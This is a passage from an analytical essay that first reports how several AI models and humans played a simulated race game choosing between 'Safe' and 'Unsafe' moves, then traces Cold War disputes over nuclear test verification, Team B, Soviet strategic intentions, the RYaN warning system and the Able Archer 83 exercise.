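| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
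| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently. When the researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns, the human records included all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fit only two, both of which began with Safe moves on each side. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. Players responded to identical payoffs by different rules, so an observer could not have predicted one player's choices by studying another's.

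A sensible-looking move does not prove that a model has followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with two letters, its play also depended on which letter stood for which option. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the table, so the differences between those models may partly reflect how well each kept track of the race.

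In races with three to five players, the effect of falling behind depended on how the researchers described the company's executive. With no description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the interpretation of the human experiment. When the prompt gave the executive a strong appetite for risk, the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. An observer who had seen only the first set of races would have wrongly expected the leader to be the more careful player in the second.

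## How Washington and Moscow disagreed about evidence of nuclear tests, 1958-1990

Unlike players in the artificial races, who could always see what their rival had just done, governments that wanted to stop testing nuclear weapons might mistake the tremor from a rival's underground explosion for an earthquake. American and Soviet officials argued about such tremors for more than thirty years. Often they had the same seismic records but disagreed about what counted as evidence of a test and how much evidence they needed.

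At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests, which put Washington under pressure to follow. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, President Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to ask scientists how to police a ban. This Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article by Scoville in the CIA's historical files, describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West, since the Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegates only presented papers.

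The experts agreed on a worldwide network of roughly 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships. They thought it could monitor explosions down to about five kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) if inspectors could visit the sites of tremors it could not identify. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, issued the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed the conclusion that supervising a ban was technically possible. He thought it even more important because the Soviet experts agreed.

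The experts had very little data. They had estimated the strength of an underground bomb's signal from chemical blasts and a single American nuclear test in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958 the United States exploded several more bombs underground, in a series called Hardtack II, and the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed. A weaker signal means that a bomb of a given size resembles smaller earthquakes, which are more common and harder to identify. To use invented numbers, if 100 Soviet earthquakes a year resemble a five-kiloton bomb and the network can identify 90% of them, 10 remain in doubt. If the bomb instead resembles smaller earthquakes, there might be 200 of them a year, and a network that can identify only 70% would leave 60 in doubt.

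The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, explained the new data to a group of senior officials. At the same meeting, Christian Herter of the State Department agreed that if the talks had to break down, it would look far better for the United States if they broke down over controls. The data were genuine, but they were also convenient for the United States, and a Soviet official could reasonably have noticed this.

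Moscow refused to hold technical talks on seismic detection and the criteria for inspections, and Herter discussed the refusal with the British foreign secretary in May 1959, according to the list of documents in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Scientists from both sides met at the end of that year but could not agree on what the Hardtack data showed. Eisenhower publicly blamed the disagreement on political control of the Soviet experts.

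Distrust also led the Americans to dismiss a useful clue. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan, and Soviet delegates reported that its signal matched that of a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist who had helped to show how a tester could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity, did not accept this, because the Soviets had given no confirming details. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, find the Soviet statement understandable because seismologists now know how much better the ground in that region carries seismic waves. By the formulas they quote, 660 tons at the main Soviet test site would produce the same signal as about three kilotons in Nevada. If Latter had believed the Soviets, the Americans might have learned of this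 difference in 1960, but they were still arguing about it in 1987.

### How many inspections

Washington wanted to base the number of inspections on the science, with more visits if more tremors went unidentified each year. Moscow wanted the two governments to settle on a number politically. It regarded foreign inspectors as spies, and Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was compared with the United States. American officials could easily take his refusal as a sign that he planned to test in secret, but a government with no such plan might also have refused in order to hide its weakness.

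The Americans at first asked for about 20 inspections a year and had come down to seven by early 1963, but the Soviets would not go above three. A misunderstanding contributed to the gap. Khrushchev wrote to President John Kennedy in December 1962 that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean remembered saying eight to ten.

Whether the gap between three and seven inspections was petty depends on what one feared. Suppose inspectors choose at random among the 60 doubtful tremors from the example and always recognise the site of a nuclear test.

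| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 43% |
| 7 | 12% | 74% |
| 20 | 33% | 99% |

Someone who thinks a single secret test would be dangerous will find even 20 inspections too few. Someone who thinks that a country needs a long series of tests to gain anything might settle for seven, and a cautious cheat might be put off by three. (Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors, which raises all these figures, but they might also drill in the wrong place.)

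Better instruments narrowed the gap between the American and Soviet positions. Time magazine reported in 1962 that American stations had clearly detected a French underground test in the Sahara from more than 5,000 miles away, and that Kennedy would probably ask for fewer control posts and fewer inspections. One of his advisers favoured having no posts on Soviet soil. But the likely American position still included some inspections, and Moscow would not accept enough to satisfy Washington.

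The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty ended most of the fallout, which the public feared, but let weapons designers continue testing underground. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, found no decline in the amount of testing as a result of the treaty.

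### Working out the size of an explosion

By the 1970s the main dispute was about the size of tests that nobody was hiding. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. The Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they were observing it from 1976.

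Seismologists measured the explosions mainly by their P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and arrive first. They calculate a magnitude from the formula m = log(A/T) + B, where A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, T is the duration of one cycle of the wave, and B corrects for distance. Because the logarithm is to base 10, a movement ten times larger adds one unit. To convert magnitude into yield, the energy of the explosion, they need a second formula fitted to explosions of known yield.

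The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara. Both sites lie above unusually hot rock, which absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that passes the energy on, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. Khalturin and colleagues quote a calibration for each site, with Y as the yield in kilotons:

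- **Nevada:** m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- **Semipalatinsk:** m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose that stations around the world record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.1, close to the largest of the disputed ones.

- With the Nevada formula, log Y is (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81, or 2.69, and the yield is about 490 kilotons.
- With the Semipalatinsk formula, log Y is (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75, or 2.20, and the yield is about 160 kilotons.

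A test near the limit therefore looks like one at more than three times the limit. The size of the exaggeration depends on the constants used. *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (National Academies, 1997) has another Nevada calibration, which gives about 390 kilotons. Small errors in the magnitude also change the estimate considerably. At Semipalatinsk, an error of 0.1 either way would move it to about 215 or 115 kilotons.

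American officials had their own evidence of the problem. In 1965 they had exploded an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island, where the ground also carries waves well, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. Seismologists could also check the yields of Soviet tests with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, compared the two methods for 33 Soviet explosions. The Nevada formula for P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did.

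### The accusations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force unit that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the unit's scientific advisers unanimously agreed that analysts should subtract a correction from Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada formula. But they recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because they wanted to be sure not to underestimate a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2 and argue for one between 0.35 and 0.45.

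Here is how the choice affects the same magnitude 6.1 signal under the first Nevada formula:

| Correction | Magnitude after correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.10 | 490 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 5.90 | 280 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 5.75 | 180 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 5.65 | 140 kilotons |

If missing a violation would do far more harm than a false alarm, it makes sense to use the low correction and accept more false alarms, much as Jervis thought it might be sensible to lean towards suspicion of an enemy. But anyone who does so has to allow for that bias when reading the results. With a correction of 0.2, a legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would come out at about 260 kilotons, and a 300-kiloton test at about 500. An official estimate of 260 kilotons was therefore better evidence that the Soviets were respecting the limit than that they were testing at twice the limit.

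Officials treated such estimates as evidence of cheating anyway. From 1981 to 1990, van der Vink and Paine write, the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gave Soviet violations as one reason the treaty was bad. The accusers also pointed to timing. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk grew markedly about two years after the limit took effect, as if the Soviets had obeyed it at first and then stopped. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the sizes had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviets might have moved their larger tests to Semipalatinsk from their Arctic site. The timing is odd enough to question, but it can't show whether the later tests exceeded 150 kilotons.

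Officials also misused the statistics. The government rated its seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300. But the Office of Technology Assessment showed that a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. The chance of three such tests all being measured that low is about one in 64,000. This calculation assumes that the errors are random. If a consistent error had made every Soviet test look smaller than it was, the Soviets could have cheated repeatedly, provided they knew about the error. But the known error made Soviet tests look larger.

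Random errors also make some apparent violations very likely. The office calculated that if a country conducts 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there is a 92% chance that at least one will be measured at 225 kilotons or more. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it.

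Many American specialists disagreed with the charges, including some at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and had no obvious interest in defending the treaty. Officials there wrote that the lab's internal studies had found no evidence of cheating, and its verification chief testified in 1987 that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Sykes (1987), in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, concluded that Americans had generally overestimated the yields and that respecting the limits had held back Soviet warhead development.

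The dissenters disagreed on some of the numbers. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated about 175 kilotons for the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk, and they expected some seismological detail to explain the excess. Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used a correction of 0.35 with different formulas and got an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest. Evernden and Marsh also argued that the larger correction must be right because it made the Soviet test programme resemble the American one. They assumed that weapons physics and military needs had forced both countries to test in similar ways, which is a fairly reasonable kind of mirror-imaging. The surface waves are better evidence because they require no assumption about how Soviet designers worked.

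Meanwhile the US government raised its standard of proof. In 1974 it had considered accuracy within a factor of two good enough to verify the treaty. By 1987 officials were asking for a factor of 1.3, which was also the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX, a new American system that they wanted to use at Soviet test sites. In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency said that the administration aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, could not yet do so, and therefore called violations likely. By that reasoning, the poor quality of American measurements counted against the Soviets, who could not have cleared themselves however much restraint they showed.

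### Measuring together

The first foreign instruments near the Soviet test site belonged to the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group. In May 1986, during a 19-month Soviet halt in testing, it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site, with staff from both countries and open data. In September 1987 the partners set off three chemical explosions of 9 to 20 tons in Kazakhstan and measured how well the ground carried seismic waves. One recording, from 255 kilometres away, clearly shows a 10-ton blast together with waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand.

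In July 1987 the Soviet government invited American scientists to measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Office of Technology Assessment reported an argument that a country which had been cheating would never have made such an offer, since the measurement would correct estimates of its past tests as well as its future ones. The offer was a much stronger signal than another denial. But it came from Mikhail Gorbachev's government, and most of the disputed tests predated him, so it shows more about what Soviet officials at the time thought the old records would reveal than about what their predecessors had intended.

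The two governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both sides used seismic stations and CORRTEX, a method that uses an electrical cable lowered into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The method needs careful surveying, because a one-metre error in the distance changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

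According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the yield of the American explosion in Nevada at about 155 to 163 kilotons. An American ambassador said that the true yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. TASS, the Soviet news agency, pointed out that the instrument the Americans favoured had just registered an American violation, while Soviet seismic stations, which the Americans considered unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons. The ambassador was probably right about the yield, but he was giving his own country the allowance for measurement error that Washington had denied the Soviets for years.

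In February 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration softened the accusation, saying that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The two governments agreed on new rules for checking each other's tests, and on 25 September the Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

Later evidence has favoured the dissenters. A Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests in 1989. Van der Vink and Paine could compare four of them with recordings from Norway, and the seismic measurements agreed with the published yields to within 30%. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a conference presentation, reports a remarkably good fit between re-analysed magnitudes from Semipalatinsk and yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s. Both sets of yields came from the accused party, which could have understated them all by the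 same proportion without worsening the fit. But American scientists had measured the September 1988 explosion themselves, which would make such a lie hard to sustain.

### Measurement or politics

On one account, the dispute ended after scientists from each country took measurements at the other's test site. In this telling, the argument over corrections no longer mattered, and senators who had doubted that the treaty could be verified had a reason to vote for it. A review in Berfrois of Sykes's memoir, *Silencing the Bomb*, gives the 1988 report and improvements in seismology part of the credit for the revised treaty.

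The order of events mostly supports the other account, that politics had already changed. The Alaskan explosion had exposed the error in 1965. Seismologists demonstrated the difference between the test sites in the early 1970s and explained it a few years later. The U.S. government accepted a correction only in 1977 and had increased it several times by 1988, yet the accusations continued. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. Moscow accepted, but Washington withdrew the offer after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviets opened their test site only under Gorbachev. A Soviet foreign ministry official said that after the Soviet halt in testing failed to win over the Americans, Moscow went along with American plans because it wanted agreements on missiles and conventional forces.

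Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that the American demand for better verification was largely a way to avoid a complete test ban. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that some colleagues valued CORRTEX for its limitations. It works only when the testing country announces an explosion in advance, so it could not help police a total ban, and negotiating over it took time away from negotiating one. If they are right, Moscow's old suspicion that Washington used verification as an excuse was partly correct, at least by the 1980s. Both writers had been involved in the dispute. Gregory van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Christopher Paine worked for the organisation that had set up the stations in Kazakhstan. But the official's words are hard to dismiss, and the Livermore findings came from a laboratory that depended on testing.

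Politics therefore better explains when the quarrel ended, because it determined who could measure what and whether leaders wanted to hear the results. Measurement let the two governments stop accusing each other without having to take each other's word. It has been less useful for settling disputes about much smaller explosions, which seismologists struggle to distinguish from earthquakes and mining blasts. In 2020 the US State Department concluded that Russia had conducted experiments that released nuclear energy, but acknowledged that it did not know how many self-sustaining ones, if any, had taken place in 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, still cited that conclusion in December 2025 as evidence that Russia gains from tests the United States has given up.

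## How Washington and Moscow misjudged each other's nuclear intentions, 1976-1984

American intelligence officers had to use Soviet missiles, military writings and speeches to infer whether Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war was worth fighting. No instrument could measure this, although seismologists could eventually work out how large a Soviet bomb had been. Soviet officers were trying to work out the same thing about American leaders. Officials from both sides have since talked about what they believed, and some of Moscow's former allies have opened their archives. These sources make it possible to compare each government's estimate with what the other was thinking, though gaps remain.

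### Team B

American intelligence agencies pool their judgments in National Intelligence Estimates. By the mid-1970s some critics thought that these estimates understated the threat from Soviet forces. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, asked a group of outsiders to examine the same secret material and write a competing assessment. Richard Pipes, a Harvard professor, led the group, which became known as Team B. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) notes that Team B acknowledged in the introduction to its report that the organisers had picked people known for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

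According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of Team B's report with approval, Team B accused official analysts of mirror-imaging, ignoring Soviet politics and culture, and looking at each weapons programme in isolation. (Snyder made a similar complaint about American planners in 1977.) Team B considered the programmes together and asked what purpose they would serve for people who believed what Soviet military writers wrote.

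It concluded that doctrine was a main cause of the Soviet build-up. It said Soviet leaders wanted as much superiority as they could get and saw nuclear weapons as a means of coercion, to use or hold back as circumstances required. It also said they believed that "nuclear war could be fought and won".

The official estimate of December 1976 was closer to this view than the quarrel suggests. It also said that Soviet doctrine treated nuclear war as winnable, and that the vigour of Soviet programmes might mean Moscow was seeking superiority. The intelligence branches of the armed services went further and said that Moscow thought it could survive such a war with enough left to dominate the world. The State Department's analysts refused to describe Soviet aims in those terms. People who had read the same secret reports therefore disagreed inside the government as well as outside it.

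The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* accepted that outsiders could legitimately review the estimates and that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it also found that Team B's members represented only one segment of opinion and had spent much of their effort attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the new one. It found, too, that someone had leaked a garbled, one-sided account to the press.

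A more basic objection to inferring beliefs from military doctrine is that nearly every army trains to win. Suppose that a government that expects to win a nuclear war is certain to teach its officers how to do so, and that a government that only wants to prevent one has a 90% chance of teaching them the same thing. Finding such teaching then multiplies the odds that the government expects to win by about 1.1. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance that Moscow expected to win should raise that to about 22%.

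Americans also talked about winning a nuclear war. *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, a defence of the Team B exercise from ten years later, mentions an American official who, when asked about emerging victorious, replied that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail deserved to be impeached. A Soviet analyst using Team B's method would have concluded that Washington thought it could win a nuclear war, and Soviet analysts did believe that the Americans were equipping themselves to fight and win one.

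### What Soviet officials later said

In 1990 John Hines, an American army officer who had become a Soviet specialist in Washington, began interviewing Soviet officers, weapons designers and party officials in Moscow. He, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull wrote up the interviews for the Pentagon in 1995 as *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, and Hines covered the same subject in his doctoral thesis. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) made the Pentagon study public in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

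The witnesses confirmed much of what Team B had written. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for the General Staff, the armed forces' central planning body, said the leadership sought superiority after reaching parity in the early 1970s. General Andriian Danilevich, a senior adviser on doctrine, agreed and added that the United States was doing the same. Soviet strategists saw no virtue in leaving their country vulnerable, and they thought a balance in which each side could destroy the other was unstable because a technical advance could upset it.

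The Soviets did not, however, expect to win a nuclear war. In 1968 Iurii Mozzhorin, who ran the leading missile research institute, told the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, that the Soviet Union could not win one even if it struck first. In 1972 officers showed the leaders the results of a simulated American attack, which left 80 million dead and 85% of industry destroyed. They then asked Leonid Brezhnev to press a button to authorise retaliation. According to Danilevich, Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders never took part in another. By 1981 the General Staff had concluded that using nuclear weapons in Europe would be catastrophic and would hinder Soviet operations.

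Soviet doctrine still promised victory because ideology required it. Tsygichko called this belief in victory "theoretical". The military never circulated the 1972 results, and later modellers protected morale by choosing assumptions that reduced the projected damage, such as a higher rate of warhead failure. Even a careful reader of Soviet military writings would have found a confidence that Soviet leaders did not share.

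Sources disagree about how widely Soviet leaders believed their country could survive a nuclear war. Burr and Savranskaya write that nobody in the leadership believed it, but Danilevich told Hines that people accepted the possibility until the early 1980s. The government had also built shelters and stored food. Tsygichko thought this showed that the leaders would have entered a nuclear war in some circumstances, though they could still have dreaded one.

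Team B had also treated the Soviet arsenal as a product of strategy. Hines's witnesses said much of it was built because factories needed orders. At one point the Soviet Union was developing 12 intercontinental missiles. In 1969 the Defence Council, the top body for military policy, could not choose between two new missiles and decided to build both. One general recalled that when the industrialist Dmitrii Ustinov became defence minister in 1976, officers felt that they "had been taken over by the enemy". Hines concluded that American restraint would probably not have slowed the build-up much. Andrew Marshall, who had sponsored the study at the Pentagon, was not fully persuaded that industry mattered so much, and retired officers had a motive for blaming it.

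Team B was right that Moscow wanted superiority but misjudged how Moscow thought it could use it. The encyclopedia article *Team B* reports that Raymond Garthoff, an American scholar of Soviet strategy, later concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong, but the interviews don't support so broad a verdict.

Hines admitted he had contributed to the confusion. In the early 1980s many American officials thought Soviet commanders would use nuclear weapons almost casually. To counter this, he stressed how seriously those commanders were preparing to fight without them. Some officials took him to mean that Moscow was planning to start a conventional war, which he did not believe.

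### Striking first

Some Americans underestimated a different danger, Soviet preemption. Preemption means attacking an enemy who seems about to attack, whereas a preventive attack comes earlier, against a threat that is still developing, as in later proposals to disable a rival's AI project. In the 1960s, Soviet crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to attach the warhead. An American strike would probably have destroyed most of the missiles before they could be launched, so the Soviet military planned to attack as soon as it saw the Americans preparing to strike.

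By the mid-1970s, Soviet missile crews could launch within about a minute of an order, and Soviet political leaders preferred to wait until an attack was under way before launching. The political leaders renounced preemption in about 1980, but the military apparently never gave it up completely.

American officials disagreed about how likely Soviet preemption was. James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, thought it a remote possibility. Burr and Savranskaya point out that playing it down was risky, because in a crisis Americans might have taken precautions that looked like preparations for an attack and so provoked one. The American war plan also had a preemptive option. Crisis stability, which is high when neither side sees a gain in striking first in a crisis, was therefore lower than either government's public statements implied.

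Soviet planners believed that the Americans meant to strike first, and one of their reasons was an unusually clear case of mirror-imaging. In the mid-1960s they set off explosives in the ground near missile silos at Semipalatinsk to simulate nuclear explosions at ground level. The shock could jam a silo door from a long way off, and in some kinds of ground an explosion a kilometre away could push the whole silo three metres out of the earth. Tsygichko's models suggested that a bomb exploding in the air would be only 15 to 25% as effective.

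The planners assumed that American scientists had found the same thing. Satellite photographs then showed American silos close together with thin protection on top. The planners reasoned that people who knew about ground explosions and still built silos like that could not expect the missiles to survive an attack, so they must intend to fire them first. Soviet officials called American land-based missiles "first-strike weapons" for the next two decades.

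The two militaries had different standards for counting a missile as destroyed. Soviet planners counted it if its crew could not launch it on time. The Americans wanted damage visible from a satellite, such as a wrecked silo door, and had kept planning for air bursts because they were the best way to cause it. The layout of American silos was weaker evidence of a planned first strike than it seemed in Moscow, though the fear had some basis, since the American war plan included a preemptive option.

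### How far to trust the interviews

Hines could not get useful Soviet documents from after the early 1960s, so he relied on what people remembered. Where he could, he interviewed them separately, asked everyone the same questions and went back over the answers months or years later. Two sources from the period support their accounts of doctrine: the General Staff's restricted journal and lecture notes that an Afghan colonel copied at the Soviet staff academy between 1973 and 1975.

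The witnesses contradicted each other on some important facts. Two of them said the Soviet Union had deployed Dead Hand, a system that could order a nuclear reply automatically if an attack killed the leadership. A third said the military had rejected it on the advice of one of those two. Danilevich said the Soviets had stopped developing it because it was too dangerous. Since even well-placed men disagreed about whether the system existed, one man's account of a meeting 20 years earlier needs support. The stories of 1968 and 1972 each depend mainly on one witness, though others described the same pessimism.

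People also tend to remember themselves as sensible. Retired generals had an obvious reason to tell an American that they had dreaded nuclear war. They had less reason to admit that their country had sought superiority, so that admission is probably more reliable. Burr and Savranskaya, in a note crediting the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, say it is still worth asking these men whether they had ever considered how their missiles looked to Washington.

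### RYaN

Germany had caught the Soviet Union unprepared in June 1941, and the Soviet leaders of the early 1980s remembered it. By 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was describing the timely detection of an attack as the agency's main task. He left the KGB in 1982 and led the country from that November until his death in February 1984. According to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, the KGB and the Stasi, its East German counterpart, worked together from 1981 to 1989 on a system for detecting a Western first strike. They called it RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

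In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts instructions and a list of warning signs. The fullest description of the signs is by the historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, who draws on a KGB catalogue of 1984. They fell into four groups:

- **Political and military:** White House secretaries arriving at odd hours, unusually full car parks, officials abruptly leaving receptions, former presidents gathering in Washington, extra maintenance on missiles.
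- **Intelligence:** more Western agents crossing into the Eastern bloc, embassies destroying papers in bulk.
- **Civil defence:** large blood drives, inspections of fallout shelters, museums closing so that staff could remove the exhibits.
- **Economic:** large transfers to banks in neutral countries, the mass slaughter of livestock.

Most of the signs the KGB looked for can have innocent causes. Officials work late before a budget deadline, and hospitals run short of blood. This ambiguity would have mattered less if the KGB had weighed the signs that appeared against those that did not. But Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that foreign posts had to report alarming information even when they doubted it.

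A simple calculation shows what this does. Suppose an officer watches 20 signs. Each has a 10% chance of appearing in a peaceful month and a 40% chance if an attack is coming. A sign that appears multiplies the odds of an attack by four, and one that doesn't appear multiplies them by two-thirds. In a typical peaceful month two signs appear and 18 do not, which together should make an attack look about 90 times less likely. But if the officer reports only the two that appeared, headquarters multiplies the odds by 16. Here is the result for a headquarters that starts out giving a 1% chance of attack:

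| What the officer reports | After one peaceful month | After two |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 signs | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| Only the signs that appeared | 14% | 72% |

After two quiet months, headquarters has concluded that war is probably coming. (The calculation treats the signs as independent, which real ones would not be.) Headquarters could correct the error by comparing the number of alarming reports with the number in an ordinary month, but only if it had a record of ordinary months. The anxiety can also reinforce itself, because worried superiors ask for more reports and then receive more alarming ones.

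The KGB also had a computer model of relative power. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, which summarises an American review of 1990, says that the model partly shaped how Soviet leaders saw the balance with the United States. Such a model can measure strength but not intentions. A hundred new American missiles would worsen the Soviet position in the model by the same amount whether the Americans built them out of fear or to attack. A government that believes it is falling behind may still treat the result as a warning and become more suspicious of ambiguous signs, such as a full car park.

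Probably no one in Moscow relied much on RYaN in 1983. Miles describes it as a research project on using computers in intelligence work. A month before the events of that November, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about it had not yet been made, and the agencies did not settle on a final list of 292 signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, thought it was a burdensome waste of time. One party official pointed out that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles, and he saw no reason to trust Soviet computers more.

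### Able Archer

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a plan for defences against nuclear missiles. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. NATO, the Western military alliance, was about to deploy new American missiles in Europe, and Soviet officials feared they could reach Moscow.

In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet forces invaded Western Europe using chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons, then nuclear strikes on East European cities, and finally an all-out nuclear attack.

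Some details were new that year. The National Security Archive (2025) quotes a British report on the exercise, according to which NATO had substantially changed its message formats and had its forces move, on paper, from normal readiness through every stage of alert. To show that it was only a rehearsal, the White House kept Reagan and other senior figures out of it. (Even the dates are in dispute. The British report has it starting on 2 November, but a letter in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) cites a US Air Force report against this, and Miles puts the exercise at 7 to 11 November.)

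Soviet air units in central Europe went on alert. American eavesdroppers picked up signs that the alert in one air army "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, decided against a matching American alert. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent an urgent telegram reporting an alert at American bases, and that the KGB feared the exercise might be cover for a first strike.

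American intelligence officials doubted that Soviet fears of war were genuine. In May 1984 Fritz Ermarth, the senior analyst responsible for the Soviet Union, wrote a special estimate concluding that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war with the United States and that Moscow was showing its strength as part of an ordinary political struggle. Ermarth later said that the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans".

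Reagan seems to have had two views of Soviet fear. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, remembered him thinking that the Soviets were either paranoid, which Americans could not let bother them, or faking fear to intimidate. But on 18 November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack, and he wondered what they had that anyone would want. He could see that they were afraid but found their fear absurd, much as Butterfield would have predicted.

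Perroots raised the matter again in a memorandum when he retired in January 1989, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, investigated. Its February 1990 report drew on more than 75 interviews. The board had little doubt that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that Washington might have inadvertently put its dealings with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It called it an "especially grave error" to assume that the Kremlin knew, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a war.

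### Was it a near-disaster?

The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for 12 years to get the board's report released, takes it as proof that the war scare was real. Nate Jones, who edited a collection of documents on the exercise, wrote that the Soviets feared an actual attack and were preparing for one.

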